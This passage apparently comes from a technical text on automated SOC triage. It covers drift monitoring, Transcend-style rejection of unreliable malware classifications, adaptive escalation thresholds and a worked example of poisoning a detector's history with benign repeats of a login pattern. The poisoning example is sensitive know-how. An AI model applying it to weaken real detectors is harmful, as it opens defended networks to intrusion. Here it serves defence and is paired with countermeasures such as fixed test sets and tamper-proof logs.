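When audit cases and staged attacks are mixed unmarked into the ordinary queue, the SOC can also use the staged attacks to measure how accurate the analysts currently are. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert can't detect when the expert recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check. The SOC should protect analysts' time for these cases during a flood, when audits are the obvious thing to cut but the system's hidden mistakes may be increasing.

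### Noticing drift

Even a well-audited threshold goes out of date as the network, its users and its attackers change. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring how far current data have moved from past data, for example with the population stability index. If a share bᵢ of past cases and a share aᵢ of current cases fall in group i, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

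Suppose 10% of cases used to have a low ETS, 30% a medium one and 60% a high one, and the shares are now 20%, 30% and 50%. The index is 0.09, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. But the number of low-scoring cases has doubled, and so has the analysts' workload. A SOC should therefore also track the escalation rate directly. Neither measure will change if an intruder imitates activity that is already common.

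When drift triggers an update, Zhang and colleagues recommend updating in two stages. The SOC first learns a new causal graph alongside the old one, without letting the new graph control anything. It then promotes the new graph only if the permitted actions stay reasonably stable and needless interventions stay within set limits. Zhang and colleagues also suggest testing each update on a fixed set of known attacks and harmless cases, and falling back to more conservative policies if results get much worse.

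Malware researchers have a more direct way to spot individual cases that a model can no longer classify reliably. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, compares a new file with known examples of the class the model assigned to it. If only 2 of 100 examples are at least as unusual for that class as the new file, the file gets a score of 0.02. When the score is below the class's threshold, the system rejects the model's answer and sends the file to an analyst. A model's own probabilities have to sum to one, so a new kind of malware can get a high probability for a familiar class because the others fit even worse. Transcend scores each class separately, so a file can score low for all of them. Barbero and colleagues (2022) developed versions that need less computation.

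C-MADF could apply the same check to actions. Before isolating a machine, it would compare the case with past isolations that analysts had confirmed. Like the detector for unusual inputs discussed earlier, the check would help more with new devices than with intruders who imitate administrators.

### Adjusting the threshold without being led

A SOC could also let the threshold adjust itself. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method of this kind in 2021 for sets of predictions. For escalation, the SOC would draw random cases from everything the system handles and update the threshold after each one:

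$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the target rate of unreviewed mistakes, γ sets the size of the steps, and e is 1 if the system acted wrongly without review and 0 otherwise. With α and γ both at 0.01, an unreviewed mistake raises the threshold by 0.0099 and any other result lowers it by 0.0001. The increases and decreases cancel out when one case in 100 is an unreviewed mistake.

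Adding up the steps shows that after T sampled cases, the average rate of mistakes differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). This holds for any sequence of data, so it requires no assumption about the attacker, but the limit is useful only after many cases. With γ at 0.01, getting within one percentage point takes about 10,000 sampled cases, or almost a year at 30 a day. With γ at 0.1 it takes about 1,000, but a single mistake then raises the threshold by about 0.1, which could suddenly send a large share of cases to analysts.

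An attacker can also poison the history the system learns from without planting false labels. Suppose the history contains 20 cases of an unusual login pattern, 10 of them malicious. At 50%, the Blue and Red policies in the earlier cost model disagree, so an analyst sees the case. The attacker then produces the same pattern 180 times without doing harm, and analysts correctly label each case harmless. The malicious share falls to 10 in 200, or 5%, which is below even the Blue policy's 9% threshold for isolation. After retraining, both policies leave such logins alone, and the attacker can use the pattern for a real intrusion.

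Those 180 records make up less than 0.2% of a history of 100,000 cases. Counting them as one incident would help, because 10 malicious cases in 21 is still 48% and the policies would still disagree. But an attacker with access to many machines could make the records look like separate incidents. Keeping the 10 original attacks in a fixed test set gives more protection, since a retrained system that ignored them would fail the test and the SOC could keep the old version running. That works only if the attacker can't edit the test set, which is another reason to follow the NCSC's advice to store logs where nobody can alter them.
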